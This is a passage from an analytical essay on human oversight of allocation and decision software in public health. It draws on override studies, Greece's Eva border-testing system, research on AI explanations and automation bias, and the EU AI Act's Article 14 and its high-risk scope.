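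In an acute emergency, more of the suggestions would probably be wrong than in this routine quarter, which favours overriding, but officials would also have less time to find out which ones were wrong. The Sierra Leone results can't show which effect would be larger.

### What discretion cost a retailer

The most direct test of overrides is an experiment at a car-parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*). The overrides significantly reduced profitability overall. Merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining ones.

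The override condition predicts this pattern. A mature product has a long sales history, so the tool is seldom wrong and most overrides make its suggestion worse. A growing product has a short history that understates future demand, and a merchant may know why customers want it. By analogy, a pharmacist's judgment should help more with a treatment for a new disease than with paracetamol in an ordinary month. The analogy is loose, because a merchant learns from the sales figures whether an override worked, while a pharmacist may never hear about the patients whom another clinic turned away.

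Other retail studies also disagree about the average effect. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites an earlier inventory study that concluded that giving store managers discretion might raise profits, because the managers had better information. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a field experiment in which an algorithm outperformed human buyers, leaving fewer products out of stock while holding less inventory. It also cites evidence that analysts were more likely to override an AI system when it had made a mistake. These results are compatible if people in some of the studies had more information that the software lacked than people in the others did.

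*Business forecasting methods* sums up the research advice as intervening sparingly, when there is important, reliable information that the forecast doesn't include. In practice, many people intervene because they see patterns in random variation, or because they think each coming period is unique and past data are irrelevant. The second reason is more plausible in an epidemic, when the coming month may be unlike any in the records. Some business staff also intervened covertly, changing the algorithm's settings or the length of the data series until it produced the forecast they wanted. A measure of how often staff accept forecasts would count these as fully accepted.

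Barely half of the firms surveyed for that paper checked whether their adjustments made forecasts more accurate. A firm or ministry that never checks can keep making harmful adjustments for years.

### Two safety margins at Médecins Sans Frontières

Planners' adjustments can waste supplies even when each one is sensible on its own. *Demand forecasting and order planning for humanitarian logistics* (Van der Laan, van Dalen and colleagues, 2016) examines how the Amsterdam branch of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières forecast and ordered over 2,000 medical items for 19 long-term projects. Field teams ordered every four to six months, and planners in Amsterdam processed the orders.

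Two of the researchers explain in an account of the study from Rotterdam School of Management (2017) that clinics tended to forecast more than they would use. The planners in Amsterdam then added safety stock. If a clinic expects to use 100 courses but asks for 120 to be safe, and a planner adds another 20%, the order becomes 144. Neither addition is unreasonable, but the clinic has 44 more courses than it expects to use. In a shortage, those courses would come from other clinics, and many medicines expire before anyone can use the surplus.

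Over the year, 22% of the charity's items ran out at some point, and 38% were at risk of expiring. The researchers attribute these outcomes to many causes, including volatile demand and weak records, so the double margin explains only part of them. The planners also weren't overriding software. The case is still relevant to allocation systems because the optimiser already accounts for uncertain demand when it spreads the stock, so a pharmacist who adds a margin "to be safe" accounts for it a second time.

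Forecasts at these projects were most accurate during armed conflicts and became worse when the fighting stopped. The researchers suspect that peace changes both the medical problems and the population. If so, local knowledge may matter most when conditions change, even for the better, rather than at the height of the crisis.

### Catching a faulty score

Experienced staff can sometimes spot when a computer's output is wrong without anyone telling them. The best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that used administrative records to give most calls a risk score from 1 to 20. Workers needed a supervisor's approval if they decided not to investigate one of the highest-risk calls.

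The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, which corrupted the tool's inputs and made its scores inaccurate for some calls. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what the workers did. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

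That is field evidence that $h$ can exceed $f$ in a public agency. The workers had heard the call and could look at the family's records, so they could notice that a low score did not fit what the caller had described, even without knowing about the fault. Many allocation officials lack this advantage. An official who sees only a quantity and the clinic's name has nothing comparable to check the quantity against.

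The study doesn't establish whether the overrides helped overall. It counts a score as wrong if the score differs from what the model should have shown, whether or not an investigation failed to protect a child. Most wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. When errors are rare, h exceeding f doesn't guarantee that overrides help, as the official with the six-to-one ratio shows.

People may also catch errors in one direction more readily than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe earlier research on sentencing in Maryland, where clerical mistakes had produced incorrect recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences. In allocation, a clinic that receives 50 courses instead of 200 will probably complain, but one that receives too many may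 not. If officials correct only the shortages that are reported, they may take the stock from clinics that have no surplus.

### What the data cannot see

Local officials may also know that a whole system is misdirected. Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, showed a prototype map of overdose risk to 11 officials from three health departments in Pennsylvania. The underlying model used mainly the state's records of controlled-drug prescriptions to predict a person's risk of dying from an opioid overdose within six months. The researchers averaged these predictions by postcode area and county to show officials where prevention work might be most needed.

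The model did well on the usual technical test. Given one person who had died of an overdose and one who had not, it would rank the first as higher-risk about 86% of the time. But everyone in the test had a prescription on record. One official pointed out that people who get no prescriptions may be in greater danger, and the database doesn't include them. Others said that the epidemic had moved from prescription drugs to stimulants and more dangerous illegal opioids, and one of them said that "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago."

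The study measured neither overrides nor errors caught, because the officials were discussing a prototype that no department had used, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. It shows that officials could identify a serious blind spot that the accuracy figure did not reveal, but not that they could have said which areas had the wrong score, or by how much. One official thought the map only highlighted places that the department already knew were high-risk.

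Overriding individual suggestions would be a poor remedy for this kind of fault. If the data omit people who use illegal drugs, every area's score is affected, and an official who adjusts only the few areas that come to mind will leave the rest uncorrected. The officials instead asked for more data, such as police and ambulance reports and counts of non-fatal overdoses. They also wanted to know about events that a state database would miss, such as the closure of a treatment facility.

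### People and AI together

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can measure how well people and software perform separately and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

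The effect of combining people and AI depended largely on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in human-in-the-loop allocation.

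In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every 100 reviews they spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they fixed. On birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, a net gain of 17 answers per 100 over the AI alone. Since the AI had only 27 wrong answers per 100 to fix, people must have corrected at least 63% of them. The results differed because people were better able to recognise the AI's wrong answers on birds than on hotel reviews.

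Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the software. If this applies to officials, their overrides would be most useful where their own estimates are already good and least useful where they depend most on the software.

These averages cover very different experiments, and most of the variation between them is unexplained. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. Dividing stock among 600 facilities by Thursday night may be such a task, because an official can't easily do it without software and the software can't phone a clinic. *Discretion in the Loop* adds that experiments with online workers often don't capture what real decision-makers know or the institutions they work in. An online worker can't know that a clinic's freezer has failed, so these experiments probably understate the value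 of overrides based on local facts.

*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* reports that combined human forecasts of new cases and deaths were about as accurate as a combination of the computational models of the time. The combined human forecasts were often more accurate than individual ones, but they were inaccurate on the spread of particular variants, about which people had little information. The participants were making forecasts, not overriding suggestions, but if the result carries over, a figure that several district officials agree on after making separate estimates deserves more weight than one official's hunch.

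### Knowledge worth acting on

For a single suggestion, the override condition becomes a threshold. If $p$ is the probability that the suggestion is wrong, the official should change it when

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

If correcting an error would gain as much as a mistaken change would lose, $p$ has to exceed 50%. If it would gain four times as much, $p$ only has to exceed 20%. Each suggestion in the example starts at 5%, so the official needs a reason that raises $p$ substantially. A vague sense that a quantity looks low might double it to 10%, which is still below both thresholds.

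A recent, specific fact about a place can easily meet the threshold. A pharmacist who has just learned that a clinic's freezer has failed can be nearly certain that delivering vaccine there is a mistake, and knows to send the doses to a clinic with a working freezer instead. The same is true of news that a health post has closed, or that several hundred displaced people have arrived since the last monthly report. Such facts are useful because the software doesn't have them yet, and the pharmacist's seniority matters little.

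Officials can make an allocation worse by adjusting for something the software has already taken into account. Suppose a clinic needs 100 courses of malaria medicine in a dry quarter and 150 in a rainy one. As the rains begin, a spreadsheet that averages the last three months suggests 100, and a pharmacist correctly adds 50% to reach 150. Sierra Leone's new system learns from the calendar and from other clinics, so it might suggest 150 itself. If the pharmacist still added 50%, the clinic would get 225 courses, 75 more than it needs. Pharmacists who had learned to correct the old tool would need to know that the new one accounts for the season, and where its records are too poor for it to do so reliably.

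If the official knows that an input is wrong, such as a zero that really means "no report", it is usually best to correct the record and rerun the allocation. An override would fix one clinic's quantity but leave the same error at every other clinic that failed to report. The official would also have to guess which clinics should give up the stock, which the software can calculate once it has the right figure.

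Some overrides reflect a different aim rather than correct an error. An official may hold back stock in case an outbreak spreads, or favour a district whose people have no other source of care. Holding back a tenth of the stock lowers this quarter's consumption, so it would appear as a loss in a trial like Sierra Leone's even if it saved lives the following quarter. Someone has to decide whether to hold stock back, but a national allocator can decide once for all districts. If each pharmacist decides separately, they may add safety margins on top of one another's, as happened in Médecins Sans Frontières clinics.

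## Can officials follow the reasoning behind a suggestion in a crisis?

A pharmacist who knows that the software already allows for the rainy season won't add a second allowance. Explanations are supposed to give officials that kind of knowledge, and their advocates usually expect them to improve oversight. Greece tried to provide such explanations in the summer of 2020 with Eva, a system that chose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, and the attempt is unusually well documented.

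### One household in six

Greece reopened to tourists that July without enough tests for all of them. New laboratory machines would have taken three to six months to arrive, and the country's experts had not approved rapid tests because they doubted the tests' accuracy. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe Eva, the software that picked travellers for testing at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age group and gender of one member. Eva based its choices on these forms and recent test results. It used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by learning from the results of earlier ones. In August and September it processed about 42,000 forms a day, and staff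 tested 16.7% of arriving households.

Over those two months, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. Greece did not run random testing alongside Eva, so the designers, who also wrote the study, estimated what random testing would have found. They could do this because Eva tested some travellers from every group and picked them at random within the group.

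Suppose 10,000 people arrive from country A and 30,000 from country B. Eva tests 5,000 people from A and finds 20 infections, and tests 3,000 from B and finds 2. Random testing would have split the same 8,000 tests in proportion to arrivals, with 2,000 for A and 6,000 for B. At the same infection rates, it would have found 8 infections in A and 4 in B, a total of 12 instead of 22.

This calculation does not depend on Eva's own risk estimates being right. It is imprecise, because the reported error implies a range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 times, although the designers deliberately made their error estimate cautious. The advantage fell to 1.36 times in October, when fewer tourists came and staff could test 31% of arrivals. Random testing is also a weak comparison. Compared with rules based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many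 infections in the peak season. Exemplars in Global Health's *machine learning tool slowed the spread of covid in greece* puts the share of infected travellers caught at about 40%, so most still got through.

### What ran overnight and what people decided

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues call their approach "human-in-the-loop analytics" in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, but nobody had to approve each day's tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, explains that the software started at midnight and had to send every traveller a code within five minutes. Border staff scanned the codes to see whom to test. They could also choose to test other people, but did so for only 0.6% of arrivals. Officials had much more control over what went into the system and what the government did with the resulting estimates.

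| Decision | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What the form asked | Officials and the designers, with lawyers and epidemiologists | Before launch |
| Which laboratories served which ports | Officials, using plots from the designers | Before launch |
| How many tests each port could use | The General Secretariat of Public Health | Adjusted during the summer |
| Which travellers to test | The software | Every night |
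| Which countries' travellers needed a negative test before departure | The COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office, after a suggestion from Eva | A week in advance |

The last decision, known as grey-listing, shows why Greece kept people involved. A week after a country went on the list, arrivals from it were 39% lower than they would otherwise have been, and the infection rate among those who came was 44% lower. Together these would cut infected arrivals by about two-thirds, but tourist businesses would lose more than a third of their visitors from that country. The taskforce typically began discussing a country when its estimated infection rate passed 0.5%, but officials didn't want a fixed cut-off because they wanted to consider other factors too.

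The designers estimate that Eva's early warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those it caught at the border. The estimate assumes that, without Eva, officials would have listed the same countries nine days later, when the published case counts caught up.

### An estimate that officials could recalculate

Officials needed infection rates they could trust for grey-listing, but the raw test results were unreliable. Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, and some countries sent very few people. If staff tested 50 travellers from a country, the raw rate would be either zero or at least 2%, ten times the typical rate. In data from late August, the raw rates were so erratic that assuming a rate of zero for every country would have been more accurate on average.

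Eva therefore blended each country's own results with the average across countries:

$$\hat r = \frac{k}{k+n}\,\bar r + \frac{n}{k+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of travellers from the country tested in the past two weeks, $x$ is the number who tested positive, and $\bar r$ is the average rate. The constant $k$ sets how many tests' worth of weight the average gets. The software calculates it from the data, and it is larger when countries' rates are similar. (In practice, Eva used separate averages for countries under different travel rules.)

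Suppose the average is 0.2% and $k$ is 300. A country with one positive in 50 tests has a raw rate of 2%, but its blended estimate is only 0.46%, because 50 tests are weak evidence. A country with 100 positives in 5,000 tests has the same raw rate and a blended estimate of 1.90%. An official with a calculator could check either figure in under a minute.

The designers also kept the number of groups small. Using every combination of region, age group and gender would have created more than 500,000 groups. Eva instead started with about 170 countries and split off a region, such as Madrid, only when its results clearly differed from what the country's rate would predict. It split off only a handful of regions all summer.

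### What one new case should do

Epidemiologists on the taskforce watched the estimates from day to day. If one traveller from country A tested positive and nothing else changed, they would expect A's estimate to rise but would not expect an unrelated country's estimate to fall. Bastani and colleagues turned this intuition into a requirement that adding one positive case should not lower any group's estimate.

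They then tried it on a gradient boosted machine, a widely used and often very accurate method that combines many small decision trees. They trained the model on 67,154 records from the two weeks before 1 September, added a single invented positive case from country A, and retrained it. The changes in countries' estimated rates ranged from a fall of 81% to a rise of 504%. The estimate that fell by 81% went from above 3%, high enough to discuss new travel rules, to around 0.6%, close to the level at which such discussions usually began.

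Methods of this kind often use random samples during training, so some of the change may have come from retraining rather than from the extra case. Bastani and colleagues don't report rerunning the method on unchanged data, which would separate the two. Either cause would be a problem for an official deciding about a border, because no one could explain why the country's estimate had changed so much.

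The blended estimate very nearly meets the requirement. An extra case raises the average a little and may also change $k$, so another country's estimate can fall slightly. Any such fall provably shrinks towards zero as the number of groups grows.

Passing this test guarantees only that a new positive case won't lower any country's estimate. An official who sees an estimate drop sharply can therefore rule out new cases as the cause, and look instead at new negative results or at old positive ones that have passed the two-week limit. Passing doesn't make the estimates accurate, since a program that always gave every country 0.2% would also pass. The test also sets no limit on rises, so the 504% jump would have passed if no other country's estimate had fallen.

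### Tests that looked wasteful

Some officials objected when Eva used scarce tests on travellers from countries that seemed fairly safe. Hamsa Bastani, one of its designers, explained in WBUR's *Smarter health* that testing the riskiest travellers finds the most cases immediately, but the system also needs data on everyone else to make good decisions later. If Eva tested only travellers from the countries with the highest estimated risk, within days it would have no recent results from the others and could miss an outbreak in one of them.

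Eva ranked groups by a score that combined the estimated rate with the value of learning more about the group. A rule that chose only the groups with the highest estimates would have skipped about 40% of the travellers Eva tested. Many of these travellers came from medium-risk groups, so the average estimated rate among those tested was only about 20% lower than it would have been under that rule.

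The designers answered the objection by putting confidence intervals on the officials' dashboards to show the range in which each group's true rate probably lay. With the same invented figures as before, a country with no positives in 50 tests has an estimate of 0.17%, but the upper end of its 90% interval is about 0.6%. A country with 20 positives in 10,000 tests has a higher estimate, 0.20%, but its interval's upper end is below 0.3%. The first country needs more tests because it is more likely to have a serious problem, despite its lower estimate.

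Some exploratory tests are necessary, but their number has to be limited. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so a system that ignored tests in progress would keep assigning more to the same uncertain group. On data for 1 September, such a version would have tested over half the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000, but only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. To avoid this, the designers had the software count each test's expected result as soon as it assigned the test. This left the estimated infection rate unchanged but reduced the uncertainty, so the next test could go to another group. The corrected version tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

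With the faulty version, officials who complained of waste would have been right. But the confidence intervals would have looked exactly the same, and a designer could have used them to talk the officials out of their objection. To see the fault, officials needed a second chart on Eva's dashboards, which showed how many travellers from each group arrived and how many the system tested. They also needed some local knowledge to interpret that chart. On one day it showed many tests for the lowest-risk group because those travellers had landed at a port with unusually large testing capacity.

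### Choosing from a plot

Before launch, officials had to decide which of 32 laboratories would process samples from which ports. More routes allowed more testing where it was useful, but each route required regular trips with special equipment. An optimiser could balance the two only if someone stated how much money it was worth spending to catch one more infection. Every allocation formula contains a value choice of this kind, and officials were reluctant or unable to name a figure.

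The designers instead ran the optimiser many times with different prices. They plotted the infections each design would catch against the number of routes it needed, and drew the designs on a map. For a subset of 31 ports and 18 laboratories, the designs ranged from 31 routes to 43, and the extra routes caught only slightly more infections. Officials could then pick a design using what they knew about local conditions. A similar comparison showed that limiting each port to one type of swab would simplify the work without reducing the number of infections caught.

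Officials who choose from such a plot still put a value on each infection, but they can see what they gain and lose. If the 31-route design caught 970 infections for every 1,000 caught by the 43-route design, choosing it would mean missing 30 infections to save 12 routes. That treats each route saved as worth at least 2.5 missed infections. Many people would find that trade-off easier to judge than an abstract question about euros per infection.

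Such a plot would also have helped in the three-district example, where the software printed one allocation and left out others with the same score. But it still leaves power with whoever decides what to plot. For example, Eva's designers limited each laboratory to 80% of its capacity because some slack keeps delays short, but they chose the figure by intuition. To see the effect of a 90% limit, an official would have had to ask them.

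### Winning acceptance and exposing mistakes

Bastani and colleagues say that transparency was crucial to winning policymakers' trust, and several ministries used Eva's estimates to place mobile testing units and direct contact tracing. But the paper describes no case in which an explanation helped an official find an error, and Greece didn't run a less transparent version of Eva for comparison. The 1.85 figure measures how well the software targeted tests, so it doesn't show whether the explanations helped officials either.

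The override condition from the previous section helps distinguish explanations that expose mistakes from those that only make officials more accepting. An explanation exposes mistakes if it makes officials more likely to override wrong suggestions without making them equally likely to override right ones. It only makes them more accepting if they override both kinds less often. Fewer overrides can still improve decisions when the software is nearly always right, but they give no protection when it is wrong.

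*Decision-Making in Disaster Relief Operations* (Simões-Marques, Teodoro and Nunes, 2022) describes a tabletop exercise that tested a system's explained advice on 12 naval officers, nearly all with experience of disaster management. The officers assigned ten response units to twenty incidents after a fictional natural disaster. The first of four scenarios considered only travel time, and the later ones added skills, priorities and the availability of units, one at a time. In each scenario the officers made their own assignments first, then saw the system's plan with an explanation in maps, tables and words.

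Most of the officers' own plans scored worse than the system's, often by a wide margin. When they worked without advice, their most common rating for how easy the task was fell from 4 out of 6 in the first scenario to 1 in the last. With advice, it was 6 in every scenario. The most common rating for whether the system's plan was good enough was also 6.

These results are weak evidence about oversight, because the exercise included no deliberately bad plan. An officer who studied each explanation closely and one who would have agreed to anything would both have given a 6. The system's plans also had an advantage, since the researchers scored every plan on the aims the system had optimised. The officers always worked without advice first, so they may have found the task easier with advice partly because they already knew the scenario.

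### When the advice is wrong

Researchers learn more about the effect of an explanation by giving people bad advice with it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2026 critique of research on explaining AI, describes a study in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A ministry that chose between two dashboards by staff preference could easily pick the one that hid more errors.

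*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to an AI's, and therefore how often they kept their own, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

| Explanation and participants | Kept own answer when AI was wrong | Kept own answer when AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 63.1% | 48.9% |
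| Bar chart, experience with AI | 41.0% | 47.0% |

The text persuaded newcomers about three times in four whether the AI was right or wrong, so they barely distinguished good suggestions from bad ones. Experienced people were more selective with the same text. With bar charts, they resisted the AI slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. These are subgroups, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that any explanation is better than none.

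People can also explain away a warning sign. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports earlier findings that when an AI gives a correct answer with a flawed explanation, most people try to make sense of the explanation before they doubt the answer. They are more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflict. This is a reason to show an estimate beside the raw counts. An official who sees a high estimated infection rate next to "0 positives in 50 tests" can ask why the two disagree.

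Explanations do help in some experiments. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on predicting diabetes, in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. Much of that effect may have come from the reflection, since participants had to stop and think as well as read.

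These tasks are very different from reviewing an allocation list under a deadline, but the same pattern is plausible there. Suppose the software suggests 50 courses of a medicine for a clinic. One explanation reads "based on past demand and local population", which sounds reasonable but would fit almost any quantity. Another reads "used 50 last month, out of stock for 20 of 30 days". A pharmacist can see at once that the clinic used 50 courses in ten days and probably needs about 150 a month. Both explanations are short, but only the second includes the information the pharmacist needs to reject the suggestion.

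### What Eva's officials could have caught

By this standard, Eva's blended estimate was a good explanation. Officials could recalculate it from three or four numbers, whereas estimating a country's infection rate from scratch would have required a statistician. They could also review a chart of fewer than 200 groups instead of more than 5,000 tests a day. Reading a one-minute explanation of each test would have taken over 80 hours a day. If a laboratory had mislabelled a batch of samples, the affected country's estimate would have jumped, and the counts behind it would have helped officials trace the jump to the batch.

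It was harder to judge whether a correctly calculated estimate was true. The designers wanted officials to compare Eva's estimates with other sources, but the obvious source, published figures on cases, deaths and testing, was a weak check. Bastani and colleagues tested whether these figures could identify the countries that Eva rated as high-risk. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their models scored between 0.50 and 0.52, rising to 0.62 when they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Some of the mismatch may come from noise in Eva's estimates, which they treated as the correct answers. Tourists were also younger than the general population, and published figures often lagged by about nine days. An official who overrode an estimate because it disagreed with the news could easily have made it less accurate.

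Other faults would not have appeared on the dashboard. Eva never found that age or gender helped to predict infection. The designers suspect this was because each household submitted one form, so a 45-year-old mother's details also stood for her teenage son. An official reading Eva's short list of groups might have concluded that age and gender did not matter. The list accurately described what the software had learned, but the official would have needed to know how families filled in the form to suspect a problem.

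## What makes human approval more than a signature?

An official may understand a suggestion and still have no effect on it. Approval affects the outcome only if the official would sometimes refuse, and would be more likely to refuse wrong suggestions than right ones. The official therefore needs information from outside the suggestion, the competence to interpret it, time to review the suggestion, authority to refuse, and no penalty for refusing. COVAX's independent group had the authority but often too little time and information. Stanford's residents could not refuse, although they had the information.

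A shortage of any one of these limits what the others can achieve. In the example of 600 deliveries with 30 errors, the official has time to check one delivery in six properly, which covers about 5 of the errors. If stock records and phone calls expose four in five of those, the official notices 4. If the official lets one in four of these through because refusing is awkward, only 3 get corrected. Perfect records, or refusals that weren't awkward, would each raise that to about 4, while enough colleagues to check the whole list would raise it to 18. Without authority to refuse, the total would be zero however many colleagues helped.

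Penalties also change which suggestions an official will refuse. Let $c_r$ be the blame an official expects for refusing a suggestion that was right, and $c_a$ the blame for approving one that was wrong. An official who wants to avoid blame refuses when the probability $p$ that the suggestion is wrong satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_r + c_a}.$$

If correcting a bad suggestion does as much good as changing a good one does harm, an official best serves the public by changing any suggestion that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If superiors criticise a needless refusal four times as harshly as a bad approval, the official's threshold rises to 80%, and the official approves suggestions that are 60% or 70% likely to be wrong. If they punish bad approvals four times as harshly, the threshold falls to 20%, and the official starts changing suggestions that are probably right. A modest hurdle doesn't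 necessarily stop officials from rejecting bad suggestions. In Allegheny County, call workers rejected faulty scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is probably the most detailed attempt to write such conditions into law. It divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. The oversight rule (current wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The safeguards must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

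The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What that could mean for 600 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies | Knowing that a clinic's records understate demand after a stockout |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Training or reminders |
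| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Knowing that another allocation may have scored just as well |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to change or hold any quantity before the order goes out |
| (e) | Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | A fallback plan, because stopping the list leaves 600 places waiting |

This list does not require a person to approve every output before it takes effect, so review by exception can comply if the risks allow it. Clause (d) provides authority, and clauses (a) and (c) concern competence. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision, requires a source of information other than the system, or protects an official who refuses. A regulator could interpret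 "support" to include time, but a ministry could also give one official 600 suggestions a day and claim to comply because the override button works.

Clause (b) is weak for a different reason, since people can be aware of automation bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* describes responsibility for the bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. The provider has to make awareness possible, but the deployer controls whether the workload leaves time for careful checking.

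The strictest safeguard in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it does not cover resource allocation. It requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border work.

### Does dividing doses among districts count?

For software that is not part of a regulated product such as a medical device, Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only if the software meets the Act's definition of AI and its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system that divides vaccine among districts could meet neither condition.

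The European Commission interpreted the first test in its *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the guidelines exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and this exclusion would cover the CDC's population formula. They also exclude systems that improve or speed up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a telecommunications program that optimises bandwidth allocation. An optimiser that divides medicine among districts does similar arithmetic. However, Sierra Leone's system also learns its demand forecasts from past records, and machine learning is a typical feature of AI under the guidelines,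 so a system of that kind would probably qualify as AI.

The exclusion is disputed. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues that the guidelines contradict a recital of the Act, under which software that enables learning, reasoning or modelling goes beyond basic data processing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, also lists "AI systems based on search and optimisation" among the technologies for bodies that certify AI, so legislators evidently expect some optimisers to count as AI systems.

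The second test is harder for an allocation system to meet. Point 5(a) of the high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate individuals' eligibility for essential services, including healthcare, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives as one example software that distributes limited home-care hours among eligible people. A health authority that used AI to rank patients for a scarce antiviral would be doing much the same. But dividing 10,000 doses among districts does not involve evaluating individuals, although it determines how many people in each district can receive one.

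Point 5(d) covers emergency calls, the dispatch of emergency first response services, and patient triage. The Commission treats software as high-risk if it recommends where to send staff to contain a wildfire, even when people make the decision. Point 5(d) does not cover software that only forecasts how the fire may spread. Sending emergency medical teams to an outbreak looks close to the wildfire case, but sending vaccine to clinics does not, unless national law treats the delivery as an emergency service. That is conceivable, because the Commission takes inspiration from a telecoms-law definition that includes rapid help against direct risks to public health.

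Greece's Eva would probably be high-risk if a government introduced it now, because the Act's border-control entry includes systems that assess a health risk posed by someone entering a member state. Dividing vaccines or medicines among districts usually seems to fall outside the high-risk list as currently worded, and none of the examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page concerns that use. The question is not settled, because the classification guidelines are still a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026).

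A system on the high-risk list stays there even if a human reviews its output. The European Commission looks at the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether or not someone signs the result. Providers can claim an exemption for preparatory tasks, such as indexing documents, but not for software that produces a specific recommendation. An AI system that ranks patients would therefore remain high-risk even if a doctor approved every name.

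A town that uses AI to share out home-care hours would need effective oversight of it, but a ministry that uses AI to divide a country's vaccine may not, because its decision is about places rather than individual people. This gap is odd because the vaccine system could harm far more people.

### Later deadlines and emergency exceptions

Even systems on the list do not have to comply yet. The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators cited delays to technical standards and to national authorities. Systems in use before those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry could therefore install a high-risk system in November 2027 and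 run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. The European Union also softened a separate duty on staff training, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Under Article 46, the Act's emergency exception, a national market surveillance authority can allow a high-risk system into use for a limited period before its provider has finished the conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. The authority must have exceptional reasons, such as the protection of life and health, and must conclude that the system meets those requirements, including Article 14. Where there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life, civil protection authorities can start using the system without authorisation and request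 it during or after use. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard the system's outputs, though this would not bring back doses already shipped.

The Article 46 exception saves less time than it might seem to, because providers of point 5 systems normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves, with no outside inspector. It also doesn't give officials more time to review suggestions during the emergency.

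### The American and British tests

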